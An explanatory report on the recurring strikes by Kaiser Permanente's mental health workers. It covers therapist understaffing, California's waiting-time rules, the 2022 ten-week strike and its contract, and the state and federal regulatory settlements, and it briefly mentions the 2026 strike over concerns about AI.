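# Strikes by Kaiser Permanente's mental health workers, 2022 to 2026, and the move from understaffing to AI

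## Kaiser, its therapists' union and the dispute before 2022

On 18 March 2026, about 2,400 mental health workers struck for one day at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system that both insures and treats its members. Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026) presented the walkout as a protest against replacing therapists with artificial intelligence, a charge that Kaiser called false. The workers' union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), had been striking Kaiser on and off for fifteen years, mostly over a shortage of therapists and the waits it caused. This history raises the question of whether the dispute over AI has replaced that older grievance or is a new form of it.

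### Insurer and clinic in one

Kaiser is a group of legally separate organisations that operate under one name, each with its own board. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Final Report, Routine Survey of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, Inc* (2013) lists a health plan that holds the state licence to sell coverage, a hospital company, and regional medical groups owned by physicians, one for Northern California and one for Southern California. The medical groups provide most of the outpatient mental health care.

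The arrangement matters most when the clinic is full. People with other kinds of insurance can call independent therapists who accept their plan. A Kaiser member normally sees a Kaiser therapist or an outside therapist Kaiser refers them to, or pays privately. In December 2019, KFF Health News' *Despite Quick Fixes, Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Care Still Lags* (the outlet has no connection with Kaiser Permanente) described the case of Matthew Wasserman, a Los Angeles man with anxiety who gave up weekly sessions with his previous therapist when he joined Kaiser. After a first appointment, Kaiser told him the next opening was three or four months away and that a contractor, Beacon Health Options, would be in touch. He called 30 to 40 therapists from Beacon's directory. Five called back, but none had an appointment he could use. Kaiser found him a regular therapist nearly four months after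 he first asked, and only after he filed a formal grievance.

### A therapist's week

A therapist spends some hours on first assessments, taking a history, making an initial diagnosis and drawing up a treatment plan. The treatment itself takes place in follow-up sessions, called return appointments. Therapists also have paid hours without appointments, which the union and Kaiser call patient care time, for writing notes, answering messages, updating treatment plans and calling other agencies.

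Since at least 2015, Kaiser and the union have bargained over how much of the week therapists spend with patients. In a statement on a strike in December 2018, Kaiser Permanente said its goal was for therapists to spend an average of 75 percent of their time seeing patients, and that the union had agreed to that figure in 2015. In a 40-hour week, that is 30 hours of appointments and 10 hours for other work. Fortune (2024) reported that by October 2024 Kaiser was objecting to a union proposal for at least 19 hours a week away from patients.

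The table uses invented figures for one therapist with 30 appointment hours a week. Each appointment lasts an hour, and each patient stays in treatment for 28 weeks.

| Invented example, one therapist | Two new patients a week | Four new patients a week |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for first assessments | 2 | 4 |
| Hours left for return appointments | 28 | 26 |
| Patients in treatment, once numbers settle | 56 | 112 |
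| Weeks between a patient's return appointments | 2 | 4.3 |

The extra assessments take only two hours, but every new patient then joins the queue for return appointments and stays in it for half a year, which lengthens the gap between sessions. Over the 28 weeks, a patient gets six or seven sessions instead of the previous 14. The wait for a first appointment has not grown, so a clinic that tracks only first appointments will not see the problem.

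To return 112 patients to one session every two weeks, the clinic needs 60 appointment hours, which requires a second therapist. It could instead discharge patients sooner or send some elsewhere. It could also move four hours from patient care time into appointments, which would shorten the gap between sessions from 4.3 weeks to 3.7. Kaiser therefore has a point that more patient care time means fewer appointments, at least while the number of therapists stays fixed, but in this example the size of the caseload matters much more.

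### What the state measured

California limits how long health plan members can be made to wait for an appointment. The Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), which regulates plans like Kaiser's, requires plans to offer urgent appointments within 48 hours, or 96 hours if the plan must authorise the care first. The limit for non-urgent appointments is ten business days for a therapist who is not a physician and 15 for a psychiatrist. These periods start when the patient requests the appointment. Until July 2022, the rules set no comparably clear limit for follow-up appointments.

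Plans must also cover mental health care on the same terms as other medical care, a requirement known as mental health parity. California has its own parity law, and Congress passed a federal one in 2008. The union came to describe the problem mainly in terms of parity, arguing that long waits for therapy were a form of unequal coverage.

In 2011 NUHW sent the DMHC a 34-page complaint that described Kaiser's mental health services as badly understaffed and often late, according to a 2015 KQED report. The department examined those services in 2012 in a routine survey, which it conducts of every plan at least once every three years, and published four deficiencies in March 2013. Kaiser did not track waiting times accurately, did not adequately monitor whether it had enough appointments, did not act effectively on the problems it found, and gave members inaccurate information about the mental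 health care available to them.

How Kaiser tracked waiting times matters because arguments about what its numbers mean recur throughout the dispute. Some Northern California clinics with no free slots put patients on paper lists or asked them to call back, and the computer started counting their wait only when a slot could be booked. If a therapist moved an appointment, the system kept the latest booking date and lost the earlier wait. In at least one medical centre, patients whom staff had squeezed in without an assigned therapist were recorded as having waited zero days.

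Kaiser then averaged the results. It counted a service area as compliant for therapy appointments if the average wait was 14 calendar days or less, its equivalent of ten business days. In one Southern California service area, monthly averages ranged from eight to 14 days, all within the limit, but the California Department of Managed Health Care found that between 17 and 40 percent of individual waits exceeded it. By the time the findings came out, Kaiser had reconfigured its booking systems and retrained its schedulers, but it had not yet audited the results, and the department marked the tracking problem as uncorrected.

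On 25 June 2013 the DMHC fined Kaiser $4 million. The fine was the second-largest in the department's history, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Hit With $4 Million Fine For Poor Access to Mental Health* (2013), and the director cited both the seriousness of the deficiencies and Kaiser's failure to correct them promptly. Kaiser appealed, then dropped the appeal in September 2014 and agreed to pay, as California Healthline's *Kaiser To Pay $4M Fine Over Violations of Calif. Mental Health Laws* reported. NUHW has since described the fine as a penalty for "falsifying" appointment records. This goes further than the department, which said the tracking failure occurred because Kaiser relied on data from providers who did not follow procedures for recording the date of a request.

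The department cited Kaiser again in 2015, after finding that some patients were waiting months to see a psychiatrist or therapist, and a third time in 2017. The third citation ended in a settlement. Kaiser agreed to pay for an outside consultant for three years to help it improve access and oversight, according to California Healthline's *Settlement Reached On Kaiser Permanente’s Repeated Mental Health Care Deficiencies*. (A much larger settlement, with the highest fine the California Department of Managed Health Care had ever imposed on a health plan, followed in 2023.)

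### The second appointment

By late 2019 Kaiser had improved on the state's measures, meeting the timely-access standard more than 90 percent of the time that year. The DMHC reported that it was also meeting the benchmarks of the 2017 settlement. Therapists told KFF Health News that the improvement was mostly in access to a first assessment. Under a programme called Connect 2 Care, patients who called Kaiser could get a phone assessment of about 30 minutes with a call-centre therapist, sometimes on the same day. This assessment counted towards the state's timely-access limits. Patients never spoke to that therapist again, and they often waited another four to eight weeks for an appointment with someone who would provide continuing treatment.

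Both accounts can be true, as the worked example shows. The regulator could not settle the matter because, as DMHC director Shelley Rouillard said at the time, the department had not yet looked at whether patients could get follow-up appointments.

Kaiser's own staffing figures suggest it had little slack. Don Mordecai, its national leader for mental health, said the California mental health workforce had grown by 30 percent since 2015 while membership grew by 23 percent. That is about 6 percent more staff per member, over a period when Mordecai said demand for care was soaring. He blamed a national shortage of clinicians and disputed the union's standard for care. He called the idea that everyone with depression or anxiety should have extended individual therapy "dated", and said primary care could treat many moderate cases. But Lynn Bufka of the American Psychological Association said every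 study of therapy's effectiveness she had seen used sessions at least once a week. The published results therefore may not apply to monthly sessions, though those could still be useful.

Kaiser and the union disagreed about how often patients were being seen late. In an NUHW survey of 759 Kaiser therapists in April 2019, only 4 percent said weekly individual appointments were available to patients who needed them. A union survey during a contract dispute is not neutral, but 4 percent is very low. Kaiser responded that more than 84 percent of the time, patients were returning on the schedule their therapists had recommended. Therapists attributed this figure to the record-keeping template, which listed the next available date under "recommended treatment options". A therapist who wanted to see a patient in one week but had no opening for six would therefore appear to have recommended six.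 Kaiser maintained that only clinicians entered the recommendations.

In 2021, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 221* (SB 221), which closed what the bill called a "loophole", the lack of a limit on waits for follow-up care. From 1 July 2022, a patient in a course of treatment with a non-physician therapist must be able to get a return appointment within ten business days of the previous one. If a plan's own network cannot provide medically necessary care in time, the plan must arrange it outside the network. NUHW sponsored the bill, as KQED noted in 2022.

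The wait may be longer if a treating or referring clinician, or the health professional doing the screening, decides that the delay will not harm the patient and notes this in the record. Both sides would probably care who writes that note and under what pressure, given the argument over the template. SB 221 also put into statute a rule about telephone calls that became important later. Unlicensed staff may ask a caller questions on behalf of licensed staff, but may not use the answers to assess the caller's condition or decide when the caller needs to be seen.

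### The strikes of 2011 to 2019

Whether strikers can count on getting their jobs back depends on why they walked out. *NLRA and the Right to Strike*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law, divides lawful strikers into two classes. Economic strikers want something from the employer, such as higher pay or better conditions. The employer cannot fire them but can permanently replace them in some circumstances. Unfair labor practice strikers are protesting against a breach of labour law by the employer, such as a refusal to bargain in good faith. The employer can neither fire nor permanently replace them, and unless they have committed serious misconduct, they get their jobs back when the strike ends, even if the employer has to dismiss their replacements.

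A union therefore has good reason to call its walkout an unfair labor practice strike, as NUHW (2026) did in March 2026. In a disputed case, the Board often has to decide whether the strike qualifies, because the union's description does not settle the question.

In a sympathy strike, workers with no dispute of their own walk out to support others. The legal risk they may run depends largely on their own union's contract, because a strike that violates a no-strike clause generally loses legal protection.

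NUHW's first strikes at Kaiser were largely about benefits. For September 2011, the union called a two-day strike by about 1,200 social workers and psychologists in Southern California and a one-day strike by about 1,500 mental health and optical workers in Northern California, with the California Nurses Association joining in sympathy. On 31 January 2012, NUHW struck for 24 hours over proposed cuts to health and retirement benefits. Associated Press' *Kaiser Permanente workers in Calif. go on strike* (2012) counted that as the fourth walkout since contract talks began in 2010. The state had already received the understaffing complaint by then, but understaffing was not yet the union's main demand.

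After the 2013 fine, mental health clinicians struck over staffing for a day on 23 April 2014, and 2,600 of them began a week-long statewide strike on 12 January 2015. NUHW's central proposal, described in *Kaiser Permanente clinicians to launch nation’s largest ever mental health workers’ strike* (2014), was for committees of clinicians and managers at each facility to set staffing levels, with a neutral expert to help when they could not agree. The union also accused Kaiser of responding to the fine by steering therapists towards first-time patients at the expense of returning ones, which is the mechanism in the table above. Kaiser frequently dismissed such complaints as a bargaining tactic. The contract reached later in 2015, after more than five years without an agreement, included raises, bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 and the 75 percent goal.

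That contract expired in September 2018, and about 4,000 NUHW members struck from 10 to 14 December, again over staffing and waits. Nurses and engineers struck in sympathy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Calif. Kaiser Mental Health Workers Start Five-Day Strike* (2018). Kaiser Permanente replied that the union mainly wanted higher wages and benefits. It said the union's other aims, less time with patients and an end to contracting with outside therapists, would make care harder to get. In 2014, though, the union had accepted outside therapists as a stopgap while Kaiser hired.

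A year later there was still no contract. NUHW planned another five-day strike for November 2019, postponed it when Kaiser's chief executive, Bernard Tyson, died, and held it from 16 to 20 December. The union wanted better pay, retirement and health benefits, so Kaiser was right that money was at issue, but the union also wanted more time for administrative work and shorter waits for patients. After the strike, NUHW said it would file a complaint with the DMHC about the tens of thousands of appointments it said Kaiser had cancelled during the five days (NUHW, *Kaiser mental health workers hold 5-day statewide strike*, 2019).

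## The ten-week strike in Northern California, 2022

The contract that followed the 2019 strike expired for Kaiser's Northern California therapists at the end of September 2021. Talks on the next one began that summer, and the hardest issue was time for what the contracts call "indirect patient care". Therapists had 15 percent of their available hours for it, and NUHW wanted 22.5 percent. Kaiser had raised its offer to 18 percent by 15 August 2022, when about 2,000 therapists began an open-ended strike. The two sides settled in October for 20 percent.

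### A year of talks

The union's opening proposals would have given therapists, and sometimes an arbitrator, a good deal of control over Kaiser's clinics. NUHW's *IBHS Summary of Bargaining Proposals* (IBHS is Integrated Behavioral Health Services, the bargaining unit) describes a joint committee to review staffing plans, with arbitration if the two sides could not agree. Therapists could decline new patients whenever existing ones had to wait more than ten business days, and would get at least 15 minutes of patient care time for each return appointment and 30 for each new patient. If appointments last an hour and a therapist sees five returning patients for every new one, patient care time would be 22.6 percent of the therapist's combined appointment and patient care time, almost exactly what the union later asked for.

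In August 2021 Kaiser's chief negotiator complained that the plan was "riddled with language like 'management shall'" and would make it impossible to run the business, according to NUHW's *IBHS Bargaining Update* (2021). The union replied that it wanted to hold Kaiser to timely care and wasn't dictating how to provide it. This denial is hard to reconcile with a staffing committee whose disputes could go to arbitration.

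The following February, Kaiser presented data on missed appointments and concluded that therapists already had enough patient care time, according to NUHW's *IBHS Bargaining Update* (2022). A missed appointment frees an hour for notes and messages, but therapists said that patients rarely cancelled now that they were being seen remotely. Greg Tegenkamp, the union's Kaiser director, said in *IBHS bargaining update* (2022) that Kaiser's own data showed the average full-time therapist seeing over three more patients a week since the pandemic and the move to virtual care. Those extra appointments took up more than three hours a week and created more notes and messages to deal with.

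NUHW was meanwhile training therapists to record when they could not see a patient as soon or as often as needed. Lawyers had helped design the training. SB 221, the state law limiting waits for return appointments, would take effect in July, and the union expected the records to force Kaiser to hire once it did. Recording these cases was a way around the record-keeping template that therapists had complained about in 2019.

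On 1 June, 91 percent of those voting authorised the bargaining committee to call an open-ended strike, according to Tegenkamp's *Members vote overwhelmingly to authorize open-ended strike* (2022). Kaiser's therapists had never held one. In July, Kaiser offered to raise patient care time to 17 percent. The union calculated that this would add eight minutes a day, compared with about 30 under its own proposal.

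### Departures, caseloads and waits

NUHW argued that heavy caseloads were driving therapists out and their departures made patients wait longer. According to a fact sheet from the union, 668 clinicians across California left Kaiser between June 2021 and May 2022, compared with 335 in the previous 12 months and 316 in the year before that. The annual rate of departures rose from 8 to 16 percent.

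These figures cover the whole state, although only the north went on strike. In Northern California, the number of clinicians who left roughly doubled, from 186 to 377. The fact sheet mistakenly calls this "a 17 percent increase", but 17 percent was the turnover rate. Tegenkamp said the 377 figure came from information Kaiser had supplied, which makes it more reliable than most numbers in this dispute.

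Their reasons for leaving are less certain. NUHW surveyed more than 200 of the departing clinicians, and 85 percent said their workload was unsustainable or that they lacked time to finish their work. Being unable to treat patients in line with clinical standards was a factor for 76 percent. The respondents may have been under a third of those who left, and the union surveyed them during a contract fight. The union had also put the share citing workload at almost 65 percent in June and over 80 percent in July, so the result probably depends on how it asked the question and whom it reached. The union's spokesman, Matt Artz, told KQED that telehealth start-ups were recruiting Kaiser therapists with good pay and remote work, which suggests that pay and flexibility mattered too.

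In *More than 2,000 Kaiser Permanente mental health clinicians to start open-ended strike* (2022), NUHW cited internal Kaiser documents on patients who had a first assessment on 13 June. Their follow-up appointments were a month away in San Francisco, more than two months in Sacramento and at least three months in some other areas. The union said patients typically waited four to eight weeks between later sessions, while SB 221's usual limit was ten business days.

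Departures can account for only part of this. Suppose 17 of every 100 therapists leave, Kaiser replaces none of them, and the other 83 share all the patients. A gap of two weeks between sessions then becomes 2.4 weeks. A gap of four or eight weeks would also require an earlier shortage, a rise in demand, or both. The union said that Kaiser was already understaffed, with one full-time clinician for every 2,600 members in Northern California. It also cited federal survey data showing that symptoms of anxiety and depression had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021.

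Besides more patient care time, the union wanted therapists to be able to stop taking new patients once they had no return appointments open within two weeks. It also wanted six return appointments for each new patient instead of five, and enough therapists employed at Kaiser to comply with SB 221.

### Kaiser's case

Kaiser agreed that it needed more therapists. It explained its position most fully in *KP-NUHW Bargaining Update, Sept. 15, 2022* (2022), saying that demand had reached a record high during a national shortage and that it was recruiting aggressively. Kaiser said it had hired about 200 clinicians since January 2021, according to Bechtel in *Kaiser mental health clinicians in California strike for better patient service*. That is well below the 377 who left Northern California in a single year, though the two figures cover different periods.

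KQED reported that counties, school districts and non-profit organisations around California were also complaining that they could not find enough clinicians. NUHW responded by citing a 2019 report in which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office found no clear evidence of a statewide shortage. That report predates the pandemic, so it does not show what the labour market was like in 2022. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser social worker on the union's bargaining committee, made the better argument that clinicians existed but did not want to work for Kaiser. Artz's remark about the start-ups is consistent with her view, but also with Kaiser's view that there was a shortage, since employers compete hardest for scarce staff.

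In July, Kaiser offered raises of 3, 2 and 2 percent over three years. By mid-August it had raised the offer to 4, 3 and 3 percent, plus a 1 percent lump sum and up to $6,300 per person in place of back pay, according to Karys (2022) in *NUHW declines KP’s enhanced proposals*. Kaiser also accused the union of widening the gap. In Kaiser Permanente's *A message for our valued mental health therapists*, two executives wrote that the sides had been about 1 percent apart on wages when NUHW nearly doubled the annual raise it was asking for, then announced a strike within days. Tegenkamp had warned in early July that inflation might justify a higher demand.

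Kaiser objected mainly to the hours. SB 221 required it to offer return appointments sooner, and more patient care time outside appointments would leave fewer appointments to offer. The bargaining team told therapists that Kaiser would break the law if it went above 18 percent.

This is correct but incomplete. A therapist with 38 available hours has 32.3 for appointments if patient care time takes 15 percent, and 30.4 if it takes 20 percent. To make up the difference, Kaiser would need about six more therapists for every 100 it had. At the union's 22.5 percent, it would need nearly ten. But Kaiser was losing 17 in every 100 each year. If the extra time persuaded six of those 17 to stay, patients would lose no appointments. The argument over hours therefore depends on why therapists were leaving, and the union's exit survey offers some evidence on that but doesn't settle it.

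Kaiser's alternative was "practice support", in which other staff would take over tasks that do not need a therapist's licence. It already used this model in Southern California, according to Kaiser Permanente's *KP-NUHW Bargaining Update, Sept. 8, 2022* (2022). The union welcomed the help but doubted it would make much difference. NUHW had told Kaiser in April that clerical staff could not write clinical notes or answer patients' messages, and that Kaiser had been promising administrative support for years.

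### From walkout to settlement

Kaiser's improved offer of 12 August required the union to accept it by 10 a.m. on 14 August, endorse it and complete a ratification vote by 20 August. *Setting the Record Straight* (Tegenkamp, 2022) recounts that on 13 August the union accepted the pay, dropped its proposal for a staffing committee and lowered its demand for patient care time from 22.5 to 20 percent for a significant number of therapists. Kaiser's negotiator, David Frizzell, called the union's moves "minor, insignificant". That seems unfair, since the staffing committee would have constrained Kaiser more than almost any other proposal under negotiation.

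The strike began two days later, with picket lines from the Bay Area and Sacramento to Fresno. The number of strikers is usually given as 2,000, which is roughly the size of the whole bargaining unit. Kaiser said on 8 September that nearly half of the therapists were working, so the number on strike by then may have been much smaller.

Before the walkout, the union had asked the DMHC to make sure that Kaiser kept treating patients and did not simply cancel appointments. The department replied that the law on timely care applies during a strike too. (Its findings on the appointments Kaiser cancelled came later.)

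Kaiser lifted the deadline on its August offer, and the two sides met again in September but made little progress. Kaiser's bargaining team called 18 percent "as far as we can go without endangering access" in Kaiser Permanente's *KP-NUHW Bargaining, Sept. 21, 2022* (2022). Several leading state politicians backed the strikers. In October, after pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom and state health secretary Mark Ghaly, Kaiser resumed bargaining. It rejected another union proposal but accepted Sacramento Mayor Darrell Steinberg as mediator, according to People's World's *Kaiser mental health clinicians’ strike now in third month*.

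The sides reached a tentative agreement in the early hours of 18 October, four days after Steinberg stepped in. Therapists ratified it by 1,561 votes to 36 in a ballot that ended on 20 October, after ten weeks on strike without pay. According to the union, the strike was the longest by mental health workers in US history at the time. Kaiser said it was "very pleased at the outcome" (KQED, *Kaiser Mental Health Workers Approve New Contract, Ending 10-Week Strike*, 2022).

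### The contract

The agreement ran from 1 October 2021 to 30 September 2025. It raised pay by 4 percent in the first year and 3 percent in each of the next three, which compounds to 13.6 percent, and added 1 percent lump sums in the second and fourth years. Full-time therapists also got the $6,300, and extra pay for bilingual therapists rose from $1 to $1.50 an hour. NUHW acknowledged in *Northern California Kaiser therapists win major gains as strike concludes* (2022) that the raises were essentially those therapists had accepted before walking out, plus a fourth year. The strike's gains were mostly in working conditions.

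| Issue | Union's demand in 2022 | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care time | 22.5 percent of available hours, later 20 percent for many therapists | 20 percent |
| Return appointments for each new patient | Six | Five, as before |
| No return appointments open within two weeks | Therapist can stop taking new patients | No such right; Kaiser states an intent to refer patients elsewhere if the ratio slips |
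| Control of return appointments | Therapist schedules one-third of them | Therapist can reserve one a week for each new patient booked the week before |
| Staffing | Enough therapists to comply with SB 221 | No hiring target |

The union can take a dispute over any term of the contract to an arbitrator, whose decision is final but who cannot add to the text. The contract prohibits strikes while it is in effect. A clause that states what Kaiser "will" do is therefore far more useful to therapists than one that states what Kaiser intends to do.

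Kaiser must provide the raises and lump sums, and must also reserve 20 percent of a therapist's available hours for patient care time. NUHW's *Integrated Behavioral Health Services Collective Bargaining Agreement* gives two examples of therapists who work 40 hours a week. One spends two hours in meetings and case consultation, which leaves 38 available hours and gives her or him 7.6 hours of patient care time. The other spends five hours on such duties and gets seven hours of patient care time. Managers may not book appointments during this time without the therapist's agreement. The union later described the clause as a guarantee of seven hours a week, and Kaiser tried to change it in the next round of talks.

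The guarantee covers hours spent on individual and family therapy in the psychiatry department. It excludes addiction medicine, crisis and triage work, and the coordinators who carry out first assessments. The union had asked for about an hour and 45 minutes a day for those coordinators. For coordinators at Connect 2 Care, Kaiser's phone assessment service, the contract provided a study of how they spent their time and a committee to discuss it.

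The scheduling rules for return appointments are partly binding. Kaiser must build therapists' schedules on a ratio of one new patient to five return appointments. A patient counts as new if the therapist has not seen them for 12 months, down from 24 months previously. Managers need a therapist's consent to fill slots the therapist has reserved, unless the slots are still empty two business days ahead.

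Even when Kaiser keeps to it, the ratio does not provide much therapy. With five return appointments for each new patient, patients get an average of five return visits once the caseload is steady. The union's demand would have raised that average to six. Some patients stop after one visit, which leaves more appointments for the others, and Kaiser can also send people to groups or outside therapists. But Jenny Butera, a Kaiser therapist in Sacramento, told the Sacramento Bee that it takes about 12 to 15 sessions for a patient to develop a bond with the therapist and start to work on things.

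The wording is weaker on what happens when a clinic falls short of the ratio. If the shortfall lasts more than a month, Kaiser's "intent" is to refer patients elsewhere. After three months of referrals, Kaiser "will adjust staffing", unless the need is temporary. The union also accepted that Kaiser might have to change the ratio to maintain the access for new patients that regulations require. Clinics could therefore still prioritize first appointments over later ones, within the limits of SB 221.

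NUHW announced "a commitment by Kaiser to hire more therapists", but neither the workload article nor the letters attached to the contract contain a number or a date for the hiring. Kenneth Rogers, a Kaiser psychologist, told the Sacramento Bee that therapists would know Kaiser was hiring enough if they could see a patient after two or three weeks instead of four.

Five committees took on the joint work on access, each with three therapists and three clinicians chosen by management. They were to cover Connect 2 Care assessments, case management, treatment tracks (structured programmes for conditions such as trauma), first appointments for children, and crisis care. Each had between 60 and 150 days to make recommendations. Kaiser "shall implement" and pay for whatever a committee's two sides agree on, which the union said was a stronger promise than Kaiser had made to earlier committees. However,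 management's members could block any recommendation by withholding agreement. NUHW said Mayor Steinberg would mediate if a committee reached a stalemate, but the contract provides only for inviting him to two progress meetings.

The terms for children's first assessments also look weaker in the contract than in the union's announcement. NUHW reported that these appointments would grow from 60 to 90 minutes. The contract requires Kaiser to include 90-minute appointments in child therapists' weekly schedules, but only while the committee on the subject is at work.

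### Telehealth and outside therapists

AI was not among the demands in 2022. *IBHS bargaining update* (Tegenkamp, 2022) listed the workload proposals in June, and neither that list nor the union's fact sheet for the strike mentions AI. The contract has no article on technology.

Telehealth was an issue in the strike because therapists said it had filled their schedules. They did not oppose it, and many wanted to work from home more. The contract describes telehealth as effective where clinically appropriate. It bases the choice between video and in-person appointments on clinical judgement, the patient's preference and "operational need", without ranking the three. Local committees of managers and therapists would recommend which services suited remote work, and remote shifts would be assigned by seniority if too many people wanted them.

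The two sides disagreed more over outside therapists. Kaiser proposed to bring in temporary agency staff as "immediate relief". Tegenkamp called them "a bandaid" because they would not change other therapists' schedules. NUHW also doubted that Kaiser's outside network could take many patients. In a fact sheet, the union cited a lawsuit in which San Diego's city attorney alleged that 38 percent of the psychologists, therapists and social workers in Kaiser's directories were not available to Kaiser members.

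Kaiser got most of what it wanted on the use of outside therapists. It could use agency therapists for 12 months and could send patients to outside providers at its own discretion when it had no appointment within the legal time limit. In return, it agreed that referring patients out to restore the ratio would not eliminate any union member's position. The workload article has no equivalent protection against losing positions to technology.

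## What regulators found about staffing and waits, 2023 to 2026

Most of the figures in the 2022 dispute came from Kaiser or the union. At about the same time, the DMHC and the US Department of Labor, which enforces federal law on employer health plans, were investigating Kaiser's mental health care. Both agencies had the power to demand Kaiser's records. The DMHC found that patients were not getting timely care, and the Labor Department alleged much the same. The agencies' evidence is better on waits than on staffing.

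### The state settlement of October 2023

The DMHC opened two inquiries in 2022. In May it began a broad "non-routine survey", which it can start outside its regular cycle when it has good cause. Complaints to its help centre about Kaiser's behavioural health care, meaning mental health and addiction treatment, had risen by 20 percent in 2021. On 22 August, a week into the Northern California strike, the department began a narrower inquiry into whether patients could still get timely appointments.

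A single settlement in October 2023 covered both. Kaiser agreed to pay a $50 million fine, more than 12 times its 2013 fine, and pledged another $150 million over five years. According to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *DMHC, Kaiser Permanente Reach Settlement Agreement to Transform Plan’s Behavioral Health Care* (2023), the $150 million is for programmes that serve all Californians, beyond what Kaiser already owes its members. The Los Angeles Times and Healthcare Brew's *Kaiser to overhaul behavioral health services following $200m settlement* (2023) instead described it as money to improve Kaiser's own services.

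The department found that Kaiser had cancelled appointments and, in many cases, had not given patients appointments that met the legal standards, which still applied during the strike. It did not give a total in its announcement. The Los Angeles Times reported tens of thousands of cancellations, and Healthcare Brew reported more than 100,000. If 2,000 therapists each had 30 appointment hours a week, they would provide about 600,000 hours over ten weeks. If half of them stayed out for the whole strike, 300,000 of those hours would be lost. Cancellation counts include only appointments already booked, so they probably understate how much care the strike displaced.

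The law makes the health plan responsible for finding patients another appointment even during a strike. But Kaiser could fairly argue that the therapists' walkout caused the cancellations, so this finding is weak evidence about staffing in an ordinary week.

The department also found that patients waited too long and that Kaiser did not supervise its medical groups closely enough or handle grievances properly. Kaiser failed to refer patients outside its network when no provider within it was available, as the law requires, a violation that can occur only when the network is short of providers. The only shortage the department named explicitly was of "high-level" facilities under contract, which treat people who need more than outpatient therapy.

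Kaiser did not contest the result. In its statement on the settlement, Kaiser Permanente (2023) took "full accountability" for its performance during the survey period, "including our shortcomings".

Most of the corrective work involved procedures. Kaiser had to write one scheduling policy for all its medical groups and outside providers, covering first, follow-up and rescheduled appointments. It had to step in when a medical group could not provide enough care, and send complaints about delays to specially trained staff. It also had to hire an outside consultant, as it had after the 2017 settlement. The department's announcement, like the union's 2022 contract, contains no hiring target.

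### The survey report of February 2025

The DMHC published the results of the non-routine survey in February 2025, almost three years after opening it. DMHC director Mary Watanabe told a hearing, which CalMatters transcribed, that the report lists 11 deficiencies in Northern California, eight in Southern California and one statewide. The department had set out to examine Kaiser's own and outside networks, how Kaiser scheduled first and follow-up appointments, and how it decided what level of care a patient needed. The department also looked at medical records and at how Kaiser monitored urgent appointments.

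Watanabe said the main deficiencies were in Kaiser's ability to provide timely urgent, non-urgent and follow-up appointments. LAist reported that Kaiser had failed to offer non-urgent appointments within the ten-day limit or ensure that patients were offered urgent ones within 48 hours.

In 2019, the department had not yet examined follow-up appointments. When it later did, it found a problem with them, as therapists had said.

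The report also faulted Kaiser for too little oversight of suicide-risk screening, in which staff ask patients about suicidal thoughts and judge how much danger they are in. This finding does not establish how many patients went unscreened or whether anyone was harmed, but it does mean that Kaiser would have had difficulty knowing.

The 2023 settlement already covered the survey in the 2025 report, so the report mostly adds detail rather than showing that Kaiser failed again after promising to reform. Kaiser told LAist that it was now exceeding state requirements for timely access. That can be true even if every finding in the report is correct, because the report covers an earlier period. Whether it is true also depends on which appointments Kaiser meant, since its good results in 2019 were for first appointments.

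Kaiser was slow to make repairs. It submitted its *Corrective Action Work Plan* (2024) to the department in August 2024, ten months after the settlement, and updated it in March 2025. In April it gave notice that it intended to extend the settlement's consultation period, according to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *Determination re Request for Consultation Period Extension* (2025). By November, Kaiser Permanente's *Update on mental health program progress* (2025) reported "significant improvements in access". The DMHC was to check progress itself with a follow-up survey within 18 months of the February report, by about August 2026.

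### The federal settlement of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, five weeks before the one-day strike, the US Department of Labor announced a settlement of three investigations into Kaiser's health plan in California. The settlement covers the millions of members who get their insurance through an employer. The department alleged that Kaiser failed to maintain adequate networks of mental health and addiction providers, and that it improperly used patients' questionnaire answers to keep them from getting care. Many members then paid for treatment elsewhere.

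Kaiser must pay at least $28,323,219 to reimburse such members, plus a penalty of $2,832,321.90, or about $31 million in total. The law sets the penalty at 20 percent of the sum recovered, but the department accepted 10 percent. Payments made since 30 July 2025 count towards the minimum, and Kaiser may use the claims process it developed for the state settlement. Kaiser might therefore have had to pay some of the $28 million anyway.

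#### Who gets money back

To qualify for a refund, a member must have tried and failed to get timely or suitable care from Kaiser between January 2021 and September 2024, and then paid an outside provider. Kaiser refunds the amount the member paid above what the same care would have cost within its network. People who went without therapy get nothing, since they have no bill to submit. Members who accept a payment give up the right to sue Kaiser for more.

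The US Department of Labor's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) lists five groups whom Kaiser must notify, and these suggest where the investigators thought patients were failing to get care. They include people who filed a grievance or appeal about getting care, people whose claims for outside treatment Kaiser had denied, and people who had a first assessment but no follow-up appointment within three months. Therapists had been describing patients in this last group since at least 2019.

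A fourth group is people who had a first assessment and exactly four follow-up appointments. The agreement does not explain the number. It also restricts reviews that take place after a preset number of sessions and could end a patient's individual therapy, so the investigators probably suspected a cut-off after the fourth follow-up.

The last group had used Kaiser's e-visit, an online questionnaire, and were directed to self-help or educational material without contact details for booking an appointment. They then had no appointment within three months. Self-help may have been the right recommendation for some of them. They can submit a claim under the notice, but it does not establish that Kaiser was wrong to turn them away.

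#### The questionnaire score

Patients filled in questionnaires about their well-being, depression, anxiety and daily functioning at their first assessment, before each therapy visit, or both. Kaiser combined the answers into a single "behavioral health index". It acknowledged that providers "may have been permitted to rely on" the scores to decide what level of care patients needed and whether they were improving. This acknowledgment is much weaker than the department's allegation that Kaiser used the answers to block care.

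Under the agreement, Kaiser may not use the score as the only basis for deciding how much therapy someone gets or for how long. The treating clinician must make those decisions. None of the commitments mentions AI, and the questionnaire can be scored without it. Using a score to direct people away from therapy would also reduce the number of appointments a clinic has to find, but the settlement does not show that Kaiser used the score for that purpose. The settlement shows that regulators were worried about standardised screening as a barrier to care before the March strike drew news coverage to automation.

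#### What Kaiser has to change

The federal agreement requires Kaiser to develop a process that keeps first assessments off a clinician's schedule when new patients would push existing patients' follow-ups past the legal limit. This closely resembles the right to stop taking new patients, which the union failed to win in 2022. If the process works, it would stop clinics from meeting the deadline for first assessments by missing the one for follow-ups. But Kaiser designs the process and the union is not a party to the agreement, so a therapist with a full caseload cannot invoke it as she could a contract clause.

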